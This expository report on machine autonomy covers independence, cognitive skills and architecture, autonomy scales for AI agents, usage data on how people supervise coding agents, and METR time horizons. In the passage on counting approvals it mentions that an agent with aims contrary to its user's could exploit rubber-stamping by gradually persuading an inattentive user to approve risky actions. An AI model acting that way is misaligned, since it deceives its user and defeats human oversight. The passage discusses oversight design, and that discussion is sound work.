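# Independence, cognitive skills and architecture as separate dimensions of machine autonomy

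## What it means to call a machine autonomous

An autonomous machine is, roughly, one that runs itself, but engineers, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers do not all use the term for the same property. An old mechanical thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off again once the room has warmed up. It does this for months unattended, so it is autonomous if the word means doing a job without human help. But it learns nothing, so if the house is empty every weekday, it keeps heating the rooms until somebody turns the dial. Anyone who expects an autonomous machine to work out what a situation calls for will not call the thermostat autonomous.

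People use different terms even for thermostats. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay on military robotics, reports that people often call old mechanical thermostats "automatic" and programmable ones "automated", while some reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct or teach themselves, such as the Nest "learning thermostat". All three kinds of thermostat run unattended, but they differ in how they work internally.

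Giovanni Sartor, a legal scholar, and Andrea Omicini, a computer scientist, both at the University of Bologna, compare four published definitions of autonomy in *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use* (2016). Two of the definitions rest on the same idea. Sartor and Omicini distinguish three dimensions of autonomy: independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture.

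### Four definitions and three properties

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in 2012. By the Board's definition, which Sartor and Omicini quote, a system has autonomy when it can perform a particular action automatically or, "within programmed boundaries", govern itself in performing it. This definition is modest, since it applies to one action at a time and the programmer sets the limits. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) that the Board meant the automation of a particular function, not uncontrolled action by computers. Slides from the Board likewise list the belief that autonomy provides independent thought as a common misperception.

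The roboticist George Bekey's definition is stricter than the Board's. It requires a machine, once activated, to operate in the real world without any form of external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. Sartor and Omicini group both definitions under "sustained independent action". On this view, a system is autonomous to the extent that it can accomplish a task by itself, with no other agent, human or artificial, monitoring and governing it. The heading fits Bekey's definition better, because the Board's wording does not require the action to be sustained. It would not exclude an airbag, which acts for a fraction of a second and which Scharre lists among the automated functions of ordinary cars. Still, both definitions concern the relation between a machine and whoever might otherwise direct it, and neither requires the machine to be intelligent.

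Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook of artificial intelligence, define autonomy by learning. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Its designers give it some prior knowledge, which will be incomplete and in places wrong, and the agent is autonomous to the extent that it can learn what it needs to make up for those defects. A mechanical thermostat is not autonomous by this definition, because its only "knowledge" is the setting on the dial and it cannot find out that the setting is a bad one. This kind of autonomy is independence from the programmer rather than the supervisor. As Sartor and Omicini explain, nobody has to reprogram such an agent or give it new directives when something unforeseen happens. A machine can be independent of one of these people and still depend on the other. For example, a thermostat that learned the household's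 habits but needed the owner to approve each change would learn just as much as one that never asked.

Sartor and Omicini use a definition of autonomy based on how a machine works internally, which they take from two Italian cognitive scientists, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. An autonomous system tends towards certain results because of its own internal constraints or representations. It perceives and interprets its environment, and it selects which stimuli to take into account. Its behaviour depends on its internal states as well as on what is happening outside. A person who hears a doorbell may answer it, ignore it because she is in the bath, or hide because she owes the caller money, depending on her internal state. An electric door that opens whenever something crosses a beam has no comparable internal state between the stimulus and the response.

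Castelfranchi had already called this idea autonomy from stimuli in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), where he connected it with the "Descartes problem", which concerns the external causes of behaviour. An agent must respond to its environment to be useful, but an agent whose environment fixes its every move does not seem to govern itself. Castelfranchi argues that a cognitive architecture lets the environment influence behaviour without determining it. The internal definition that Sartor and Omicini borrow is only one part of his theory with Falcone. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) also lists independence, autonomy about goals, autonomy about norms, and discretion in carrying out a delegated task.

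What would it take to remove each kind of autonomy? To end a machine's independence, it is enough to appoint a supervisor who must approve every action; nothing inside the machine has to change. To end its capacity to learn, an engineer can freeze whatever it has stored, and it may go on working alone for years with the knowledge it has. To end the internal mediation, the engineer would have to rip out the states that stand between sensor and action and wire the one straight to the other. The result might still run unattended, as the electric door does. These are three different operations on a machine, which is decent evidence that the definitions describe three different properties. (The last operation would usually destroy learning as well, since learning has to change something inside.)

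The disagreement extends to official documents from a single government department. The Board counts an automatic action as autonomous, but the US Defense Department's roadmap for unmanned systems, reproduced at length in Omicini's lecture slides *On Autonomy*, treats "automatic" and "autonomous" as mutually exclusive. According to the roadmap, an automatic system can follow a path that somebody else has laid down and correct for small disturbances, but it cannot work out the path from a goal. An autonomous system directs itself towards the goal and selects its own behaviour. The thermostat is therefore autonomous by the Board's definition but only automatic by the roadmap's.

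### The three dimensions and the parts of architecture

Sartor and Omicini do not pick a winner among the definitions. They keep all three properties and treat each as a matter of degree.

Independence is the degree to which a system carries out a given task without intervention from a given outside party. Scharre points out that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until one specifies the task. For example, a self-driving car handles the route, but a passenger still chooses the destination. One must also specify the outside party, because a robot that takes every instruction from a central computer may need no human and still depend on the computer.

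Cognitive skills are a system's abilities to perceive, infer, learn, predict, plan and decide, regardless of who supervises it. Russell and Norvig's definition covers only one of these skills, learning. Cognitive architecture is how the system is built to exercise these skills, meaning the internal organisation that turns inputs and internal states into behaviour.

Sartor and Omicini set out the whole division in their chapter's abstract, which names three aspects of architecture: adaptiveness, teleology and multi-level autonomy. Teleonomy is a fourth. The phrase "teleonomic cognitive architecture" appears in cartabinaria's *Lesson_12_Intelligent_Weapons*, a set of student notes on a lecture that reports Sartor's views. Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition also allows for teleonomy, since it refers to internal constraints *or* representations.

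Teleonomy is a system's reliable tendency to produce a result because of its design, selection or training. It does not require a represented goal. The mechanical thermostat's design makes the room tend towards the set temperature, although the device contains no description of a warm room that guides its action. Teleology here means the guidance of behaviour by a goal that the system itself represents, as in a navigation program that stores a destination and compares possible routes to it. Adaptiveness is the capacity to change one's own internal states or rules of behaviour to cope with the environment, as a learning thermostat does when it revises its heating schedule. Multi-level autonomy means that a group and its members can each be autonomous to different degrees. For example, a swarm of small robots might search a building without outside direction while each robot does little more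 than respond to its neighbours.

The thermostat's status under the internal definition was unclear. It meets the condition about tending towards a result but fails the one about interpreting and selecting stimuli. Separating these aspects of architecture lets us describe it as teleonomic, but neither teleological nor adaptive.

Sartor and Omicini claim that the three dimensions are "orthogonal", meaning that a system can exhibit very different levels of autonomy under each. Similarly, a town's latitude does not determine its altitude. Read this way, the claim is about which combinations are possible, and it would still hold if the three tended to rise together in practice.

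Scharre also distinguishes three dimensions and calls them independent of one another, but his are the command relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision the machine takes over. His command relationship is close to Sartor and Omicini's independence, and his complexity combines what they separate into skills and architecture. His third dimension has no counterpart in their scheme, which describes the machine and its supervision but does not by itself measure how much is at stake in the task. Scharre's examples are a toaster and a land mine, which both work by simple mechanical switches with no human involved after activation but carry radically different risks.

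### Origin in the debate on autonomous weapons

Sartor and Omicini divided autonomy into independence, cognitive skills and architecture to clarify the debate over regulating autonomous weapons, and in particular to settle who bears responsibility for deploying them in war. Their chapter appears in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), edited by Bhuta, Beck and colleagues, in the part on "Meanings of autonomy and human cognition under automation".

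The debate over autonomous weapons involves both independence and cognitive skills. A common test of autonomy, which the preprint *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* adopts, is whether a weapon selects and engages targets without any intervention by human operators, which tests only independence. But the abstract of *Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes its subject as weapons to which people delegate human cognitive functions, so it also concerns cognitive skills. Omicini (2018), in the later lecture slides *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, says that who pulls a weapon's trigger matters less than who decides to pull it, and on what evidence. The objection that no human approves a strike is about independence, while the objection that a weapon cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is about skills. A better sensor might answer the second objection without addressing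 the first.

### Technical and philosophical autonomy

The word also has an older and more demanding sense. "Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and an autonomous city had its own laws. Moral philosophers after Immanuel Kant applied the idea to people. Omicini, following the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes moral autonomy as the capacity to deliberate and to give oneself the moral law, rather than merely follow other people's orders.

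In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, Haselager (2007) argues that roboticists came to use "autonomy" to mean performing tasks independently, while philosophers use it to mean the capacity to choose one's own goals, so the two groups cannot have a straightforward debate. A roboticist may call a vacuum cleaner autonomous because nobody steers it, while a philosopher may deny this because somebody else decided that it should clean floors. They can both be right because they are using the word in different senses.

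Haselager also asks what makes a goal one's own. He suggests that it is having a body and continually working to keep it stable. A bird that fluffs its feathers in the cold and a thermostat that turns on the boiler both regulate temperature, but only the bird dies if it fails. If Haselager is right, a thermostat that learned better schedules would be no closer to having a goal of its own.

Definitions of autonomy only partly divide engineers from philosophers. Castelfranchi, writing about software agents, separates executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. In Omicini's summary, an agent has executive autonomy when it can achieve a given goal by itself, and motivational autonomy when its goals are in some way self-generated. Executive autonomy alone is not enough, on this view, for "real autonomy". The US roadmap requires only executive autonomy, since its autonomous system chooses its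 behaviour to reach a goal that humans have set. For programming, Omicini uses a literal but very thin sense of self-government. He defines an agent as a computational entity that contains its own control and a criterion for governing it, and adds that it need not have a goal.

Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) argue that "autonomy" has a normative meaning in human life, concerning how things ought to be, and an empirical meaning in technical practice, describing how a device works. They warn that using human vocabulary for technical functions invites people to describe robots as if they might be responsible for what they do. That nobody was steering a machine is a fact about how it operated, and this fact alone does not show that the machine ought to answer for the result. The literature on weapons mostly uses the descriptive sense. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned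 with risks from powerful technologies, observes that writers in this field seem to mean a system's ability to operate free from human influence and involvement, whereas most dictionaries put free will or freedom of action first.

From here on, this report uses "autonomy" in its technical, descriptive sense, which covers the three dimensions of independence, cognitive skills and architecture. A machine can rank high on all three without choosing its own ultimate goals, giving itself a moral law or deserving blame.

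## Independence from outside control

A simple autopilot holds an aircraft's course and altitude without the pilot touching the controls. A more advanced one can also plot a route and avoid obstacles, and some systems can land the aircraft on instruments, but a person still has to refuel it. *Autonomy* (2020), a guide from the University of Queensland's law school, uses this example to argue that there is no clear point at which the aircraft as a whole becomes autonomous. Calling it autonomous is shorthand for saying that the functions people regard as critical run without a pilot.

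An autopilot that steers by satellite may need no instructions from the pilot, but it will lose its way if the operator switches the satellites off. Castelfranchi and Falcone would count this as a lack of autonomy, because they treat an agent as either autonomous or dependent on others with respect to a resource it needs and a goal it has to achieve. Independence from outside control is narrower. The satellite operator supplies a signal but does not intervene in the flight, so the aircraft can be highly independent in this sense while relying completely on the satellites.

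Independence depends on both the task and the outside party, so a full statement of it has the form "system X is independent of party Y for task T." Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, adds context as a fourth element, since X may be autonomous from Y in one setting and not in another. An aircraft might choose its own route over open sea but not near a busy airport. One can also include the context in the task ("choosing a route over open sea"), so that no fourth element is needed. Either way, which of two machines is more independent may change with the task or the supervisor.

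### Autonomy from stimuli and from other agents

Castelfranchi's 1995 paper considers two candidates for Y. The first is the environment, from which an agent's internal states give it some autonomy. In later slides, Castelfranchi explains this in terms of goals. An event matters to an agent because it shows whether a goal is satisfied, and the agent acts only if it is not. When it starts to rain, a person with washing on the line runs outside, while her neighbour stays in his chair. She runs partly for the sake of dry washing, which does not exist yet.

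Second, a machine can be independent of other agents, which Castelfranchi calls social autonomy. His distinction between executive and motivational autonomy applies to this kind of independence. A courier who must deliver a parcel by noon but picks her own route has executive autonomy. She would have motivational autonomy too if she decided for her own reasons whether to carry parcels at all. Independence as a dimension of machine autonomy mostly concerns executive autonomy, because it takes the task as given.

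An agent with its own goals can still obey orders. Castelfranchi distinguishes goals that somebody writes into an agent from goals that the agent adopts. The agent has no real choice about the first kind, but it can refuse the second and needs a motive to adopt them. An employee who follows an instruction because she wants to keep her job has adopted her manager's goal.

Omicini sets out Castelfranchi's conditions for an agent to be *fully* socially autonomous:

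- It has goals of its own, which do not derive from another agent's will.
- It can decide between conflicting goals, whether they are its own or adopted.
- It can adopt goals from others, and so is open to influence.
- It adopts them by choosing among them and its other goals.
- It adopts them only if it sees this as a way of achieving some of its own goals.
- Nobody can modify its goals directly. Anyone who wants to change them must first change its beliefs.
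- Nobody can change its beliefs automatically either, because it decides what to believe on many criteria.

The last two conditions describe what Castelfranchi calls a "double filter" against influence. Suppose a manager wants an employee to work on Saturday. She cannot give him this goal directly, but she can tell him that Saturday work pays double. He first decides whether to believe her, which depends partly on her credibility. If he does, he then decides whether the money is worth more to him than the weekend. Castelfranchi adds that promises and threats do not work on beliefs, so the manager cannot pay the employee to believe that the work is interesting.

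The condition about self-interest is the most doubtful. A person who helps a stranger and expects nothing in return does not seem less autonomous, and in 2011 Castelfranchi allowed that adoption can, rarely, be altruistic. The two filters are a more serious obstacle for machines. An engineer who can open a file and overwrite a program's goals or stored data bypasses both, so a program can run unattended for months and still fall far short of full social autonomy. This is not obviously a defect, because owners who could alter a machine only by persuading it would find it hard to correct a mistake in its goals. Castelfranchi also argues that social dependence and power relations should limit an agent's autonomy.

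### Ability and permission

"Autonomous" can mean either that a system is able to act unaided or that it has permission to, and a machine can have one without the other as easily as a person can. A trainee pilot may be able to land an aircraft alone while the instructor insists on keeping a hand on the controls, and a tourist who hires a motor boat is allowed to steer it but may not know how.

Some definitions of autonomy require both permission to act and the ability to choose how. Casanovas and Noriega (2025), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, quote one that they call paramount in defence and cybersecurity studies over the previous ten years. Under this definition, autonomy results from delegating a decision to an authorised entity, which may act within specific boundaries. The system must also be able to compose and select different courses of action to accomplish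 its goals.

It helps to distinguish a system's ability from its permission to act because different people change them in different ways. Engineers may need months to build a more capable system, while an owner can extend its permission in a second by changing a setting. Neither determines how independently the system actually runs. An owner may grant permission and still supervise the machine closely, and a machine may act without permission if nothing enforces the rule.

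### Scales of independence

Engineers have graded independence for decades. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, the practice began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled underwater machines. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model with types of automation as well as levels, an addition that matters more for cognitive skills than for independence. The Levels of Robot Autonomy, which is easy to confuse with Sheridan and Verplank's scale, also has ten steps. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists them, from manual control through shared control and decision support to supervisory control and full automation.

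The US roadmap for unmanned systems has only four levels, which Omicini reproduces:

1. *Human operated.* A human makes all the decisions, although the system may report what its sensors detect.
2. *Human delegated.* The vehicle performs functions such as engine control by itself, but a human must switch them on and off.
3. *Human supervised.* A human gives general permission or direction. The system can then start actions in response to what it senses, within its current tasks.
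4. *Fully autonomous.* Humans give the system goals, and it turns these into tasks and performs them without human interaction. A human can still step in during an emergency or change the goals, perhaps after a long delay.

The top level of this scale requires a skill as well as independence, because the system has to work out tasks from a goal. A land mine can run for years without anybody intervening, but it does not qualify because it works out no tasks. The roadmap recommends "sliding autonomy", in which the level adjusts to the operator's workload and apparent intentions.

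A machine may help set its own level of independence. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* proposes an autonomy scale from 0 to 5 for artificial agents, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. An agent at level 3 has full autonomy in some conditions and decides when to hand control back to a human.

### The level as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. They propose a scale based on five roles that a user can play.

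| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything; the agent helps on request or makes suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve consequential actions, supply passwords, resolve failures |
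| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Here, an observer can only switch a "fully autonomous" agent off. This is a stricter use of the term than the roadmap's, which lets humans change the goals of a level-4 system while it runs.

The user can be another AI agent. Feng and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent and so becomes that agent's user. If the chatbot checked every answer and the patient never saw the exchange, the medical agent would have close supervision from a machine but none from a person. A single autonomy level for the medical agent would hide this difference unless the supervisor was also named.

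Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same while the design of its interaction with the user changes. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 3, the agent plans the research but asks the user which literature to explore more deeply. At level 4, it chooses a format for the report and asks only for confirmation, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report.

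This is a thought experiment, but one plausible case is enough to show that capability does not determine how independent an agent is. Developers can always make a capable agent less independent by having it wait for approval. Feng and colleagues point out that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. A thermostat does this too. On a hard task, a weak agent that never consults anybody is still independent, but it will fail. Capability therefore limits how much independence is *useful* for a given task, but developers can grant more or less than that.

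Other scales tie the two more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that the levels of autonomy in Morris and colleagues' work on artificial general intelligence correlate with levels of generality, and that Morris and colleagues expect higher autonomy as capabilities progress. This is compatible with the view of Feng and colleagues if progress makes more levels practical and developers choose among them. (The two scales also use "consultant" in opposite ways. For Morris and colleagues the consultant is the AI, which contributes only when a human invokes it, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the user, whom a more independent agent consults.)

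Feng and colleagues reintroduce capability when they propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If not, a user becomes more involved each round until the agent passes, and the involvement it needed determines its level. But this test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. An incompetent agent built to run with no means of user input is level 5 by design, yet it would fail the first round. Raising the threshold could also lower an agent's level without any change to the agent. The procedure is a reasonable way to find out how much independence an agent can handle, but that differs from how much its designers have given it.

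Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body should issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. The level of autonomy may be chosen separately from the agent's capabilities, but a new tool can change how often the agent needs to ask for human input.

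### Counting approvals in a 20-step task

An obvious way to measure independence is to count the steps a system takes without approval. Suppose a charity uses a software agent to tidy its donor list and write to the donors, and the job takes 20 steps. The agent reads and compares records in steps 1 to 13, permanently deletes the duplicates in step 14, drafts and checks a letter in steps 15 to 19, and emails the letter to 3,000 people in step 20. If the charity's director approves *k* of the steps, the share taken without approval is (20 − *k*)/20.

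| Steps approved | Calculation | Share taken without approval |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0/20 | 0% |
| 5 | 15/20 | 75% |
| None | 20/20 | 100% |

The share treats all steps alike, although only steps 14 and 20 are irreversible. It is 75% whether the director approves steps 1 to 5 or steps 3, 8, 14, 19 and 20. In the first case, she checks some harmless reading, and the agent makes the deletion and sends the emails on its own. In the second, she sees both irreversible actions.

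It also leaves out whether the director can judge what she approves. Suppose the agent is about to delete 40 genuine donors by mistake. If the director must approve all 20 steps, she soon clicks through without reading and has perhaps a 10% chance of noticing the error. If she must approve only five, including the deletion, she reads each request and has an 80% chance. On these invented figures, the wrong deletion goes ahead 90% of the time when the agent needs approval for every step, and 20% of the time when it takes three quarters of its steps alone. Feng and colleagues also worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and add that an agent with aims contrary to the user's might exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Even a careful director cannot find the 40 mistakes if the request reads "Delete 212 duplicate records?" without listing them.

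The number also depends on what counts as a step. If the software grouped the same twenty steps into ten pairs, and the director's five approvals fell in five different pairs, the share would drop from 75% to 50% even though she reviewed the same things.

Finally, counting approvals does not measure how detailed the original instructions were. The University of Queensland guide separates the quantity of human interaction from its quality. A pilot who can tell an aircraft to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane has given it more autonomy than one who must specify coordinates, altitudes and speeds. If the director left the agent alone after giving her instructions, the share would be 100% whether she had written ten pages on how to treat every kind of duplicate or just "tidy up the list".

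### How much independence people give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how closely people supervise agents in ordinary use. It draws on interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, including a sample of 500,000. It also covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data by hand, so Claude, the company's own AI model, did much of the classification.

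The first measure was the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

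By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Someone who counted only approvals would see only that they supervised less.

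The interruption figures are weaker evidence of careful oversight than they look. If experienced users' turns run longer, they have more time to interrupt each one, so the rate per turn could rise even if nobody pays closer attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone.

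Claude Code also limited its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. Anthropic therefore describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product, rather than a fixed property of the model. This is close to Castelfranchi's relational view, which was not based on usage data.

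Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. It reasons that improvements in the models alone would have made the longest turns jump in length at each release, but they lengthened smoothly. This suggests that something besides ability affected the length of turns, though harder tasks and a changing group of users could also have affected it. Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But an improved agent that needed less help would produce the same results, so they do not show that ability was going unused. An overhang is plausible, since most turns are short, but these measurements do not establish its size.

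Among the tool calls from customers' agents, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, appeared irreversible. Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The irreversible actions correspond to steps 14 and 20 in the charity's task. Because the 73% is an average over all calls, we can't tell from it whether a human was involved in those 8,000. Human involvement was also less common in harder work, at 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

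The data cover one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

Based on its findings, Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval for every action, because it thinks this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the example of the charity's director clicking through 20 requests lends its argument some support. The alternative still depends on someone being able to tell that something is going wrong. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine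 or finance may take significant effort. A supervisor in those fields could watch every step and still not know when to intervene.

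## Cognitive skills and how they are measured

How much supervision a machine needs depends partly on how good it is at the work, and few machines are equally good at every part of a job. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automated systems, divided a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. They graded how much of each stage a machine takes over from a person, which is partly a question of independence. The stages also work as a checklist of skills, since a machine can do well at one and badly at another.

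### The four stages in a weeding robot

Imagine a robot that drives along rows of carrots and sprays the weeds. It photographs the ground, classifies each plant as a carrot or a weed, decides which plants to spray, and aims a nozzle at them. Suppose the field contains 1,000 weeds. The camera captures 980 of them, and leaves hide the other 20. The software recognises 90% of the weeds in the pictures, or 882. The robot decides to spray every plant it classifies as a weed, and its nozzle hits 99% of its targets, so it sprays about 873 weeds.

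With a perfect nozzle, the robot would spray only 9 more weeds, while with perfect recognition it would spray 97 more. A farmer who knows only that the robot sprays 87% of the weeds can't tell which part is worth improving.

The decision stage adds no errors to this calculation, because the robot always applies the rule "spray every weed" as written, but the rule itself may be bad. If the farmer likes to leave poppies at the edge of the field for the bees, a robot that recognises every poppy and sprays it has analysed the field correctly but decided badly, and a better camera would not fix that.

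In *Artificial Intelligence and New Paradigms of Human Decision Making*, Rotolo distinguishes epistemic cognition (knowing how things are) from practical cognition (knowing what should be done) and argues that people delegate both to machines. Acquiring and analysing information are epistemic, and selecting a decision is practical. Carrying out the decision mostly requires neither, although aiming at a leaf that moves in the wind takes a little of both. Part of the chapter expands on a 2015 paper he wrote with Sartor and Nehal Bhuta.

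According to Rotolo, people delegate thinking to a machine because they cannot give it complete knowledge in advance. For example, nobody can tell a weeding robot where next week's weeds will come up. The less the instructions specify, the more the machine has to work out for itself. It may have to choose between known methods, adapt an old plan to a new situation, look for further information or build a plan from scratch. The instruction "keep this field healthy" requires far more cognitive skill than "spray these 40 coordinates", which requires almost none.

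Rotolo is more cautious about practical cognition. Doing a task appropriately often means weighing values other than the assigned goal, in circumstances nobody predicted, and he thinks it remains to be seen when people can entrust such tasks to machines. Practical skill is also harder to test. Anyone can check whether a plant is a poppy, but judging whether it was right to spray it requires knowing what the farmer cares about.

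### Breadth, difficulty and reliability

Cognitive skill is always relative to a range of tasks and environments. The robot's 90% recognition rate holds for one carrot field in one kind of light. In a field of onions, or on a wet morning with mud on the leaves, the rate might fall to 60% even though the robot has not changed.

Calling one machine "more skilled" than another can mean that it handles more kinds of task (breadth), handles harder ones (difficulty), or succeeds more often at tasks of a given kind and difficulty (reliability). A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, and almost never makes a mistake, but it can do little else. A new office assistant can attempt hundreds of different jobs but will get some wrong. Asking which is more skilled overall is not very useful. A buyer also learns little from a figure like "99% accurate"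 without knowing how difficult the tasks were, since almost any system is more reliable on easier tasks.

For an AI model, the environment includes the software that connects the model to the task, which engineers call a harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether systems can work out how unfamiliar puzzle environments operate. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it used a specialised harness to get that score, and scored 62.7% with the test's neutral harness. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models on equal terms, while the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with a good harness. The test's organisers pointed out that both scores measure performance on closed, predictable puzzles, not on the open-ended problems people meet elsewhere.

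### METR's time horizon

The difficulty of tasks as different as fixing a bug and breaking a cipher is hard to compare, so METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time each takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

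METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
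2. An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve is logistic and fitted to the logarithm of human time. One can write it as p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half.

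Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

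Opus 4.6 has about twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. Taken at face value, it had become able to do much harder tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on the easier ones. (The intervals overlap so heavily that the comparison is only suggestive.)

The two values for Opus 4.6 imply a b of about 0.6, a very gentle slope. Its predicted chance of success on a 24-hour task, twice its horizon, is still 40%. By extrapolation, the curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about 20 seconds or less. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, the extrapolation shows that a long 50% horizon guarantees little to somebody who needs a task done right nearly every time.

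METR's supply of hard tasks limits how far the scale reaches. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the figures moved somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a different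 set of tasks, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### What the horizon leaves out

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

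An agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still be consistent on many individual tasks. METR examined the results of an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon averages over these groups, but a user who knew which tasks were in which group could rely on the agent for some tasks and avoid using it for others.

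METR's task times come from people who know little about the project beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than somebody already familiar with the code. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

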